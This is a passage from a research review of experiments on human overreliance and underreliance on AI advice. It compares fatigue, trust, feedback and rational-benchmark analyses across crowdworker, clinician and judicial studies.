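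The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test for wrong cues gave a Bayes factor of 1.01, which means the data fit a change and no change about equally well. The tired sessions always came last, so practice could have cancelled out an effect of fatigue. Trained personnel searching for mines may also stay more careful than crowdworkers. Still, if a night without sleep did not visibly increase overreliance, 20 minutes of reading biographies seems unlikely to do so through tiredness alone. This doesn't rule out an effect of boredom, because people can be bored without being tired.

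Overreliance can occur even in a short series. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots considered only three flight scenarios each. In the third, the AI recommended diverting to Hanover, which was a bad choice because of traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who saw the recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI (p = 0.02, one-sided). The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.9 to 39. But three decisions are too few for the pilots to have become complacent through repetition.

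The longer series in the seven listed papers did not obviously produce more overreliance either. Lai and Tan's participants made 20 decisions and accepted about 74% of wrong predictions in the heatmap condition, a larger share than Zhang and colleagues' participants accepted over 50 decisions. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to settle the question.

Individual habits of reliance seem to form quickly. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens, using a list of rules and an AI's recommendation. They weren't told whether their answers were right. Those who over-relied more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the second ten (p < 0.0001). This doesn't show whether average overreliance rose, because everyone's rate could rise together and leave the ranking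 unchanged.

An earlier experiment in the same paper alternated five-minute shifts with and without a timer. People who had worked against the timer once kept working quickly after it disappeared. A hurried start can therefore affect later decisions in a way that looks like growing complacency. Because of this carryover, the second experiment used separate groups with and without the timer, and the timer raised overreliance among people who saw the advice before answering (p = 0.008).

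### Trust may start high instead of growing

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people who never learned whether an AI was right did not become easier for it to persuade as they became more familiar with it. In the first two experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions on science and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them, or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

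The table shows how often students in the fifth conversation switched to the chatbot's answer. These were questions on which they had been unsure.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | With feedback (123 students) | Without feedback (128 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The chatbot's record influenced students only if they learned the right answer after each conversation. Even then, those who had seen it fail four times in a row followed it 61% of the time. Students did not become more persuadable from one conversation to the next. They trusted the chatbot from the start and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer only once the chatbot had proved itself.

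A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a question that each student had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, the always-right chatbot talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. Some students saw only a one-line hint from the AI, which is closer to the advice in the biography task. The hint persuaded far fewer students, but again the AI's record mattered only with feedback. The always-right AI persuaded 25% and the always-wrong AI 6% with feedback, compared with 19% and 16% without it.

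Five conversations may be too few for trust to build, so these results don't rule out trust growing slowly over 50 decisions, but they make it less likely that familiarity is the main cause of overreliance. Jones and colleagues also cite older experiments in which people learned how good a human advisor was without feedback. In one, participants guessed the dates of historical events, and an advisor's guess could be centuries off, which told them a lot about the advisor, whereas a wrong answer to a two-option question looks much like a right one.

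People tend to rely on an AI more when they report trusting it more. Srinivasan and Thomason tested doctors as well as lay people, who received feedback and rated their trust after every decision. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. So if trust did rise during a series, overreliance would probably rise too. But these are correlations, and may partly reflect differences between trusting and sceptical doctors.

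### First impressions and slow learners

The order in which people see the AI's errors can also affect their trust. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people the same 40 images of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated AI that was right on 19 of them. Some participants saw all the right labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust in the system after every five images.

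The order made a large difference to people who had studied entomology. Those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, which mostly stayed low. One wrote that the system had improved towards the end, "but by then I distrusted" it. For novices, the order made no significant difference. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they could not see most of its mistakes. The study measured trust and not whether people accepted advice when making their own decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about overreliance.

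In the alien study, the AI always gave the best recommendation in the first two puzzles, so that early errors would not put people off it. Zhang and colleagues' blocks have a similar effect, because participants see at most one error in the first five biographies. But in both studies, the good start may make people trust the AI more than a random one would.

Even clear feedback has a limited effect on people's stated expectations of the AI's accuracy. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks (grammar, travel planning and questions about images). After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change. On average, estimates moved about half as far as they would under the formula above, but when people did change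 their estimate, they moved it almost the full distance.

Someone may learn something but leave their estimate unchanged, because they changed their mind by only a point or two and didn't bother to move the slider. Feedback can also mislead people, as it did in Green and Chen's study, where it made predictions worse. Gradual learning of the AI's accuracy is not a very convincing explanation for the results of Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The paper describes no feedback, so participants could learn only from the errors they noticed, and those would have lowered their trust.

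### Rare errors

Psychologists have studied a different problem with long series: people miss things that seldom appear. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* separates two causes: time spent on a task, which makes people worse at noticing rare signals, and complacency, which comes from working with a very reliable system. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detect more of a system's failures when it fails more often, though they still do worse than people working without the system.

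The same pattern appears when people label images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets as the targets became more common, but raised more false alarms. In one study, targets appeared in 10% of the images, and people missed more than half of them. Combining several people's answers did not remove the effect. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that advice can add to the problem. When participants searched mammograms for rare cancers, a computer aid helped them find the cancers it marked correctly, but they missed a large proportion of cancers when it was wrong.

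Errors are fairly common in the experiments on AI advice. Zhang and colleagues' AI, for example, was wrong on one biography in five. An AI that was wrong once in a hundred decisions might produce more overreliance, but a 50-decision study could hardly measure it, because at least half of the participants would see no errors. Studying such a system requires a long series of decisions or very many participants.

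### Days and weeks

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most researchers measure reliance in a single session, so they cannot tell whether its effects last. The paper describes a few longer studies. In a field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time although they knew it was imperfect. Among chess players followed over time, improvement depended on how they used AI feedback. The paper also describes studies of repeated legal decisions, including *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, that varied the AI's accuracy and the type of explanation. Trust depended on both, and on when the errors occurred.

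The logistics result looks like trust growing despite visible errors, which Jones and colleagues did not find over five conversations. Both results could be right if trust grows over weeks of useful work rather than over minutes. But professionals who keep using a tool that saves them time may have good reason to trust it more, and they could do so without accepting more of its errors.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

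A better test would give everyone the same short set of decisions and vary only what they did beforehand. For example, each person could judge ten biographies with AI predictions, two of them wrong, drawn from a large pool so that the results would not depend on two particular errors. One group would start with this test. The second would first judge 45 other biographies with the AI, as in a normal study. If the second group accepted more errors than the first, the long series would have had an effect, and four further groups would show why:

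- Rest: 45 biographies with the AI, then the test a day later.
- No AI: 45 biographies without any predictions, then the test.
- New AI: 45 biographies with the AI, then the test with what participants believe is a different system.
- Poor AI: 45 biographies with an AI that is right only half the time, then the test.

The table shows how often each group is expected to accept wrong predictions, compared with the group that started with the test. The row for learning is based on the assumption that people underestimate the normal AI at first.

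| Explanation | Rest | No AI | New AI | Poor AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Same | More | More | More |
| Trust through familiarity | More | Same | Same | More |
| Learning the AI's accuracy | More | Same | Same | Less |
| Practice at the task | Less | Less | Less | Less |

Several of these could operate at once, so real results would be messier. A seventh group that took the test without AI would show how many of the errors people make anyway.

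This design needs far more people than Zhang and colleagues had. If each person sees two wrong predictions and people vary as much as assumed earlier, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability takes about 230 people per group, or about 1,600 for seven groups. That is feasible, since Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 people for each of their three tasks. Most of the cost would come from the 45 preliminary biographies, which produce no test data but whose effect the experiment is designed to measure.

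## Did participants rely on the AI too much, or at the wrong times?

Zhang and colleagues' participants accepted more of the AI's mistakes as they made more decisions, but their answers probably became more accurate. A high overreliance rate therefore does not by itself show that people should have relied on the AI less. They may have relied on it about the right amount but in the wrong cases, or even too little.

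### Four results under one name

Zhang and colleagues list seven papers as having found overreliance, but those papers report four different kinds of result.

| Result | Reported by | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People give the AI's wrong answers more often when they see its advice | Schmidt and Biessmann; Liu and colleagues | Whether its right answers helped them more |
| Explanations seem to raise agreement with the AI even when it is wrong | Lai and Tan; Bansal and colleagues | Whether people would have done better by agreeing less |
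| Reliance does not follow the accuracy of the advice | Green and Chen; Wang and Yin, on the forest task | How much people should have relied on the AI overall |
| People do worse than they would alone on the cases the AI gets wrong | *To Trust or to Think* | Whether they could have recognised those cases |

All four are compatible with people relying on the AI too little overall. The terminology adds to the confusion, since under the dominance view that Raees and Papangelis describe, switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

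### What accepting advice is worth

The accuracy formula from the court tasks applies to any task with two options:

Accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the AI's accuracy, and a and b are the shares of its right and wrong recommendations that people accept. If people become more willing to accept advice, so that a and b both rise by x points, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × x. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, a 10-point rise in both adds 5 points of accuracy and 10 points of overreliance.

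Something very similar happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Its 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Some saw only an overall recommendation. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation.

| Shown to participants | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
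|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Acceptance of right advice rose by 9.6 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 8.4, so participants mostly just agreed with the AI more often. The separate verdicts had an effect only when they matched. Participants seem to have taken a match as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched.

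A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, better than any group did. Overall, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. In any task, people score below the AI alone when they reject its right answers more often than they correct its wrong ones. With two options, that happens when more than half of their rejections are mistakes.

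The gap was much wider for Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Out of every 100 reviews, participants who saw the AI's answer with a heatmap rejected about 18 of its 87 right predictions and accepted about 10 of its 13 wrong ones. Their overreliance rate was 74%, but overreliance accounted for only about a third of their 27 or 28 mistakes.

A participant who accepted every prediction would have scored 12 points higher than the best condition and had an overreliance rate of 100%. Because the AI was right 87% of the time, participants could have beaten it only by rejecting wrong predictions at no less than 6.7 times (0.87 ÷ 0.13) the rate at which they rejected right ones. In the heatmap condition, they rejected 26% of the wrong predictions and 21% of the right ones.

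### When people had knowledge to lose

Accepting all the AI's advice would also have raised scores in the meal task from *To Trust or to Think*, but people in that task knew much more before seeing any advice than those in the hotel task. The table compares the two tasks. Researchers did not report how unaided people in the hotel study did on the cases the AI got wrong, so that figure assumes they were guessing.

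| | Hotel reviews, AI's answer and heatmap | Meals, ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Score from random guessing | 50% | 10% |
| People alone, on the AI's errors | About 50% | 49% |
| People with AI, on the AI's errors | 26% | 8% |
| People alone, all cases | 51% | 42% |
| People with AI, all cases | 72.5% | 56% |
| AI alone | 87% | 75% |

In the hotel study, the correct answers that participants gave up were mostly lucky guesses. In the meal study, participants had to choose among about ten ingredients, so a score of 49% reflects real knowledge.

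In the meal task, a person who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong ingredient, so the term (1 − b) in the formula becomes the share of the AI's errors on which the person finds the right answer. Per 100 questions, participants lost about 10 right answers because of wrong suggestions (0.25 × 41) and gained 24 because of right ones (0.75 × 32). If they had taken all the right suggestions and kept their own judgement for the rest, they would have scored 75 + 0.25 × 49, or 87%. The meal task is therefore the clearest case among the seven papers of people relying on an AI at the wrong times.

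### Separating how much from how well

A person who knows nothing about fake reviews makes a sensible choice by accepting a prediction from an AI that is 87% accurate. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, the usual formula still counts the choice as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this kind of measure "outcome-graded" and object that it depends on luck. They contrast it with a "strategy-graded" view, in which reliance is appropriate if people defer to the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would.

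Guo and colleagues developed a way to measure this. They begin with a contradiction in the literature. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on the AI too little. But researchers who apply the usual definition to the same data often find that the main loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people relied on the AI too much.

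Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who, in each case, sees the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. Consider again the invented participant, who was right on 37 of 50 cases alone, advised by an AI that was right on 40. The two disagreed on 17 cases, and both were right on 30 of the others. Suppose that the disagreements fall into two kinds that an attentive person could recognise. In ten of them, the AI is right eight times, and in the other seven it is right twice. The calculation then needs four scores:

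| Score | How to get it | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow the AI, the better of the two alone | 40 |
| Rational benchmark | Follow the AI in the ten favourable disagreements and the person in the other seven | 30 + 8 + 5 = 43 |
| Benchmark at the participant's own reliance level | Follow the AI in only eight disagreements, all of them favourable | 41.8 on average |
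| The participant's actual score | | 41 |

The most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources is 43 − 40 = 3 answers. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of this possible gain:

- Reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom = (43 − 41.8) ÷ 3 = 40%
- Discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases = (41.8 − 41) ÷ 3 = 27%

The participant achieved the remaining 33%. By the usual formula, this person had an overreliance rate of 50%. But by Guo and colleagues' definition they under-relied on the AI, because they followed it in 8 of the 17 disagreements and a rational decision-maker would have followed it in 10.

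Reliance loss and discrimination loss need different remedies. Someone with a high reliance loss may only need to know how accurate the AI is, while someone with a high discrimination loss needs help seeing which cases the AI gets wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

They applied the method to three earlier experiments. On Bansal and colleagues' law school questions, participants in every condition beat the rational baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues suspected, but this explained very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from poor discrimination between cases where they should and shouldn't have followed the AI, so persuading them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

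On the hotel reviews, the rational benchmark was barely higher than the AI's score. Participants could add almost nothing to the AI's performance, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance whatever they did.

In the third experiment (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), participants predicted rearrest. Some saw the algorithm's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. The original analysis found no clear difference between the groups. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the algorithm.

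### Limits of the rational benchmark

The benchmark is hard to estimate when the cases are texts. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues treat the experiment's own data as a complete description of the task. A law school question has one right answer, so a decision-maker who knew those data would know which questions the AI got wrong. No participant could know that, so some of the "discrimination loss" only reflects how hard the questions were. Guo and colleagues also made a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

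The method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's. This fits yes-or-no tasks, but not estimates of a borrower's risk, where people often settle on a number in between. The method also cannot show whether discrimination loss comes from people misjudging the AI or misjudging themselves.

Another limit is that the hotel study paid the same for every right answer, while some mistakes outside an experiment can do much more harm than others. Suppose an AI that checks skin lesions is right 87% of the time whichever answer it gives, and it calls a lesion harmless. A doctor with no other information who accepts that answer has a 13% chance of missing a cancer, and one who rejects it has an 87% chance of ordering an unnecessary biopsy. If missing a cancer is more than 6.7 times as bad, the doctor should reject the advice, even though most of these rejections will be wrong.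 Guo and colleagues' method can include these differences in its scoring rule, but the answer then depends on who decides how bad each mistake is.

The law and the need for accountability are also reasons not to let an AI decide alone, even where it would score higher. Lai and Tan cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that courts should not use a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can be held legally responsible but an algorithm can't, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses.

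A person who accepts every recommendation formally satisfies such a rule but adds no check on the AI. They match its accuracy, but they would not notice if it got worse, as Liu and colleagues' AI did on younger defendants. The highest-scoring policy in a short experiment can therefore be a poor one for an institution.

### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

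| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In the used-car experiment, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. On that scale, people with AI help scored about 7 points higher than people alone, but nearly 3 points lower than whichever did better alone, people or the AI.

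The third row is the most relevant to overreliance. When the AI alone did better than people alone, people with its help did worse than the AI alone, so on average they would have scored higher by accepting all its advice. The problem therefore cannot be that they accepted too much advice across the board.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate, but different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

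Real differences between experiments, rather than sampling error, account for 97.7% of the variation between comparisons, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular task. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that researchers publish more often when AI help improves on people's unaided work, which may have inflated the +0.64. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone.

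Whether the AI gave explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found a possible reason. The typical study was a single session, with a median of 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Among comparisons where people saw explanations, human–AI teams averaged +0.30 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone when there was feedback, and −0.31 when there was none.

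Explanations may therefore help only people who can find out when the AI was wrong. But the interval for the +0.30 runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Also, none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Feedback made predictions worse in Green and Chen's study, where chance played a large part in each outcome. Berger, Burton and colleagues warn that noisy feedback makes learning harder.

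### Advice compared with a second opinion

Berger and colleagues' *Beyond AI advice* pools over 41,000 individual decisions from ten data sets, which makes it possible to see how people handled disagreements with the AI. The subjects include skin cancer, deepfake videos, news headlines and the beer, book and hotel reviews. The paper compares ordinary AI advice with a method in which a person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

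People and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. Out of every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements where the AI was right and about 13 where the person was right. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. The table converts the pooled rates into numbers of right answers.

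| How the disagreement ends | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person keeps their first answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The person sees the advice and decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| The AI's answer always wins | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People with advice switched in about 29% of disagreements, although the AI was right in 62% of them, so they relied on it far too little. They also had trouble telling when to switch. Berger and colleagues measure this ability with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

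d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The pooled rates give z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43, which is low. If people were no better at telling right advice from wrong, but accepted advice as often as would serve them best, they would get about 21.5 of the 34 disagreements right. That is 4 more than they did, and barely more than if they always followed the AI. To get the other 12.5 right, they would have to get better at telling right advice from wrong. This calculation is rough because it treats ten very different data sets as one.

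Having a second person break ties was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the AI was wrong, however, tie-breaking was about 12 points less accurate than advice. Judging the two methods only by how often a wrong AI answer prevails would therefore favor the one that is less accurate overall.

Underreliance was also the more common failure in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right answer from the AI, and gave up 1.7% of their own right answers for a wrong one. The second rate rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer. As in the used-car study, people took agreement between sources as a sign of accuracy.

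A second opinion is not always the better choice. It requires another person in 22% to 49% of cases, and the comparison sets two people and an AI against one person and an AI, so the extra person may account for some of the gain. It also depends on people knowing something about the task. If all the judgements are independent and h is the accuracy of each person alone, the method's accuracy is

h × p + h² × (1 − p) + h × (1 − h) × p

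For the hotel reviews, with h = 0.511 and p = 0.87, this comes to about 70%, less than the 72.5% that people reached with the AI's answer and a heatmap. Berger and colleagues found the second opinion worse than AI advice in only three comparisons, all on hotel reviews, where the accuracy of tie-breaking was close to chance.

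## Do the findings hold for professionals, real institutions and chatbots?

At least six of the seven listed papers used crowdworkers, who had little training in the task and lost very little money when they made a mistake. Doctors and judges have years of practice and are accountable for their decisions, so they may be harder to mislead. They also increasingly get advice from language models that write in full paragraphs, whereas most crowdworkers saw a label or a score.

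### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) reported an early experiment with professionals in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants in 17 scenarios built from five imaginary patients. Five scenarios had no advice, and the other 12 had a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was wrong in four. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and the clinicians were scored on these ratings.

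Clinicians averaged 0.357 alone, 0.384 with correct AI advice and 0.299 with wrong AI advice. The gain from correct advice was not significant, but the loss from wrong advice was (p = 0.002). Correct advice in 8 of the 12 scenarios added a total of 0.22 (8 × 0.027), and wrong advice in the other 4 removed 0.23 (4 × 0.058), so clinicians did no better overall with the AI than without it.

Copying every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Choosing a correctly recommended drug scored 1, so an average of 0.384 means that clinicians followed at most 38% of the correct recommendations. By the specialists' ratings, they lost more through underreliance than through overreliance. But no choice of antidepressant is certainly right, and a psychiatrist who disagrees with the specialists may have good reasons. The researchers also presented each recommendation as the output of a different model, so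 clinicians could not learn how good the advice was.

Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who called themselves "extremely familiar" did so 5% of the time. Clinicians with greater familiarity tended to score lower and be more confident. Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct, so rejecting nearly all of them was a poor strategy.

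Several later experiments used medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested primary care physicians on photographs of skin diseases.

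Two other studies used advice from a language model. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave radiologists difficult published cases. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gave dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions.

| Study | Participants | Cases each | Wrong advice | Effect of wrong advice | Compared with |
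|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | 17, of which 12 with advice | 4 | Score fell from 0.357 to 0.299 | Unaided work |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* (mammograms) | 27 radiologists | 50 | 12 | Right answers fell from 80–82% to 20–46% | Cases with right advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | 20, judged twice | – | Experts gave up right estimates for wrong advice at a rate of about 7% | Unaided work two weeks earlier |
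| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | 12 | About 2.5 | No drop in accuracy | Unaided work |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | 20 | 4 to 7 | Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 25–80% of cases | Other formats of advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 16 | About 2 | Physicians gave up 17 of 48 right answers | Their own first answers |

Wrong advice misled professionals in most of these experiments, but the size of the effect varies widely, partly because the comparisons differ. The mammogram figures compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, so the fall includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues also made the first ten suggestions right, to establish the system's credibility. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which errors by decision-support systems made wrong clinical judgements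 26% more likely in relative terms, such as a rise from 20% to about 25%.

The experts made the second set of estimates two weeks after the first, so they were less likely to anchor on their first answers. They gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate. People typically move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, so these experts relied on the AI more than people usually rely on each other. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

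### Does expertise protect people?

In the mammogram study, more experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The least experienced were right on 19.8% of these mammograms, the moderately experienced on 24.8% and the very experienced on 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time. More experienced pathologists also depended less on the AI.

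The claim that doctors can resist wrong AI advice rests largely on work by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. They had to type in up to three diagnoses from a photograph, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower that figure by at most 11.5 percentage points. Lay people in the same paper only had to decide whether a picture showed a mole or a melanoma, and they were right about 70% of the time without AI.

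In a better test, 320 medical students did the physicians' task and deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement, especially if a language model had written an explanation. This fits the cognitive forcing results in *To Trust or to Think*.

Physicians also ignored much of the AI's good advice. The AI was right on about 79% of their cases, but with its help they ranked the right diagnosis first only about 33% of the time. They included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so many apparently listed the AI's suggestion without ranking it first. That could be reasonable in practice, since a doctor can order tests for several conditions.

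There is little sign that training people about AI protects them from overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

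Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no unaided group, so, as with the mammograms, part of the 28 points may be the benefit of correct advice that the misled physicians did not get.

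### Judges and other officials

Field studies can't measure overreliance on wrong advice in the same way. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. But researchers can measure whether advice changes decisions.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a study of bail in Kentucky by the economist Alex Albright. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. The scoring system in force in 2011 had 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. Judges did not see the points, only whether the defendant's risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

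In June 2011, the state passed a law recommending that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Defendants with 13 and 14 points differ very little (a single past felony conviction is worth one point), but the recommendation applied only to those with 13. Albright found that decisions to set no money bail rose by 50% just below the cut-off and did not change just above it. The risk assessment was the same before and after the law, so the recommendation itself must have changed judges' behaviour.

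Judges still often overrode the recommendation. Just before the law, 90% of cases scored low or moderate, yet judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of those cases. The rate just below the cut-off was probably no higher than this average, because these were the riskiest of the moderate-risk defendants. If so, a 50% rise would bring it to at most 48%, and judges would have departed from the recommendation more than half the time.

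Albright's explanation is that the law changed who gets the blame. The public can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a harmless person is jailed. After the law, a judge who released someone could point to the legislature. Crowdworkers don't have to worry about such blame, which is one reason to doubt that their reliance on risk scores predicts what judges will do. New recommendations can also have the opposite effect, and McKay mentions a setting where they increased immigration detention.

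The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues also found little sign that officials simply follow a score. But neither study shows that officials use advice well. Kentucky judges who ignored a recommendation may have known something about the defendant that the 12 questions didn't cover, or they may only have been protecting themselves.

Evidence from a real clinic is similar. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, specialists saw some patients with the help of a chatbot called PreA and others without it. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of doctors' notes apart did little better than chance (p = 0.81), which the researchers take as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text.

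But doctors could also have adopted much of the AI's advice without any visible effect on their notes, if it usually agreed with what they would have written. And if they accepted a few serious errors, a test on the notes as a whole would probably miss them.

### What a chatbot changes

A chatbot's answer may be partly right. If it names the right drug but the wrong dose, a doctor who prescribes the drug at the correct dose has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few studies of reliance on language models had mostly avoided this problem by asking people to judge whether statements were true. In trials with doctors, experts instead grade the doctor's reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. This works for free text, but it gives a score rather than an overreliance rate.

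Another difficulty is that a chatbot's error rate can change with the format of its answer. Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to diagnose the same 20 cases in three formats. It was right on 75% of cases when it gave a plain answer, 80% when it reasoned step by step and 65% when it listed five possibilities in order of likelihood (counting only the first).

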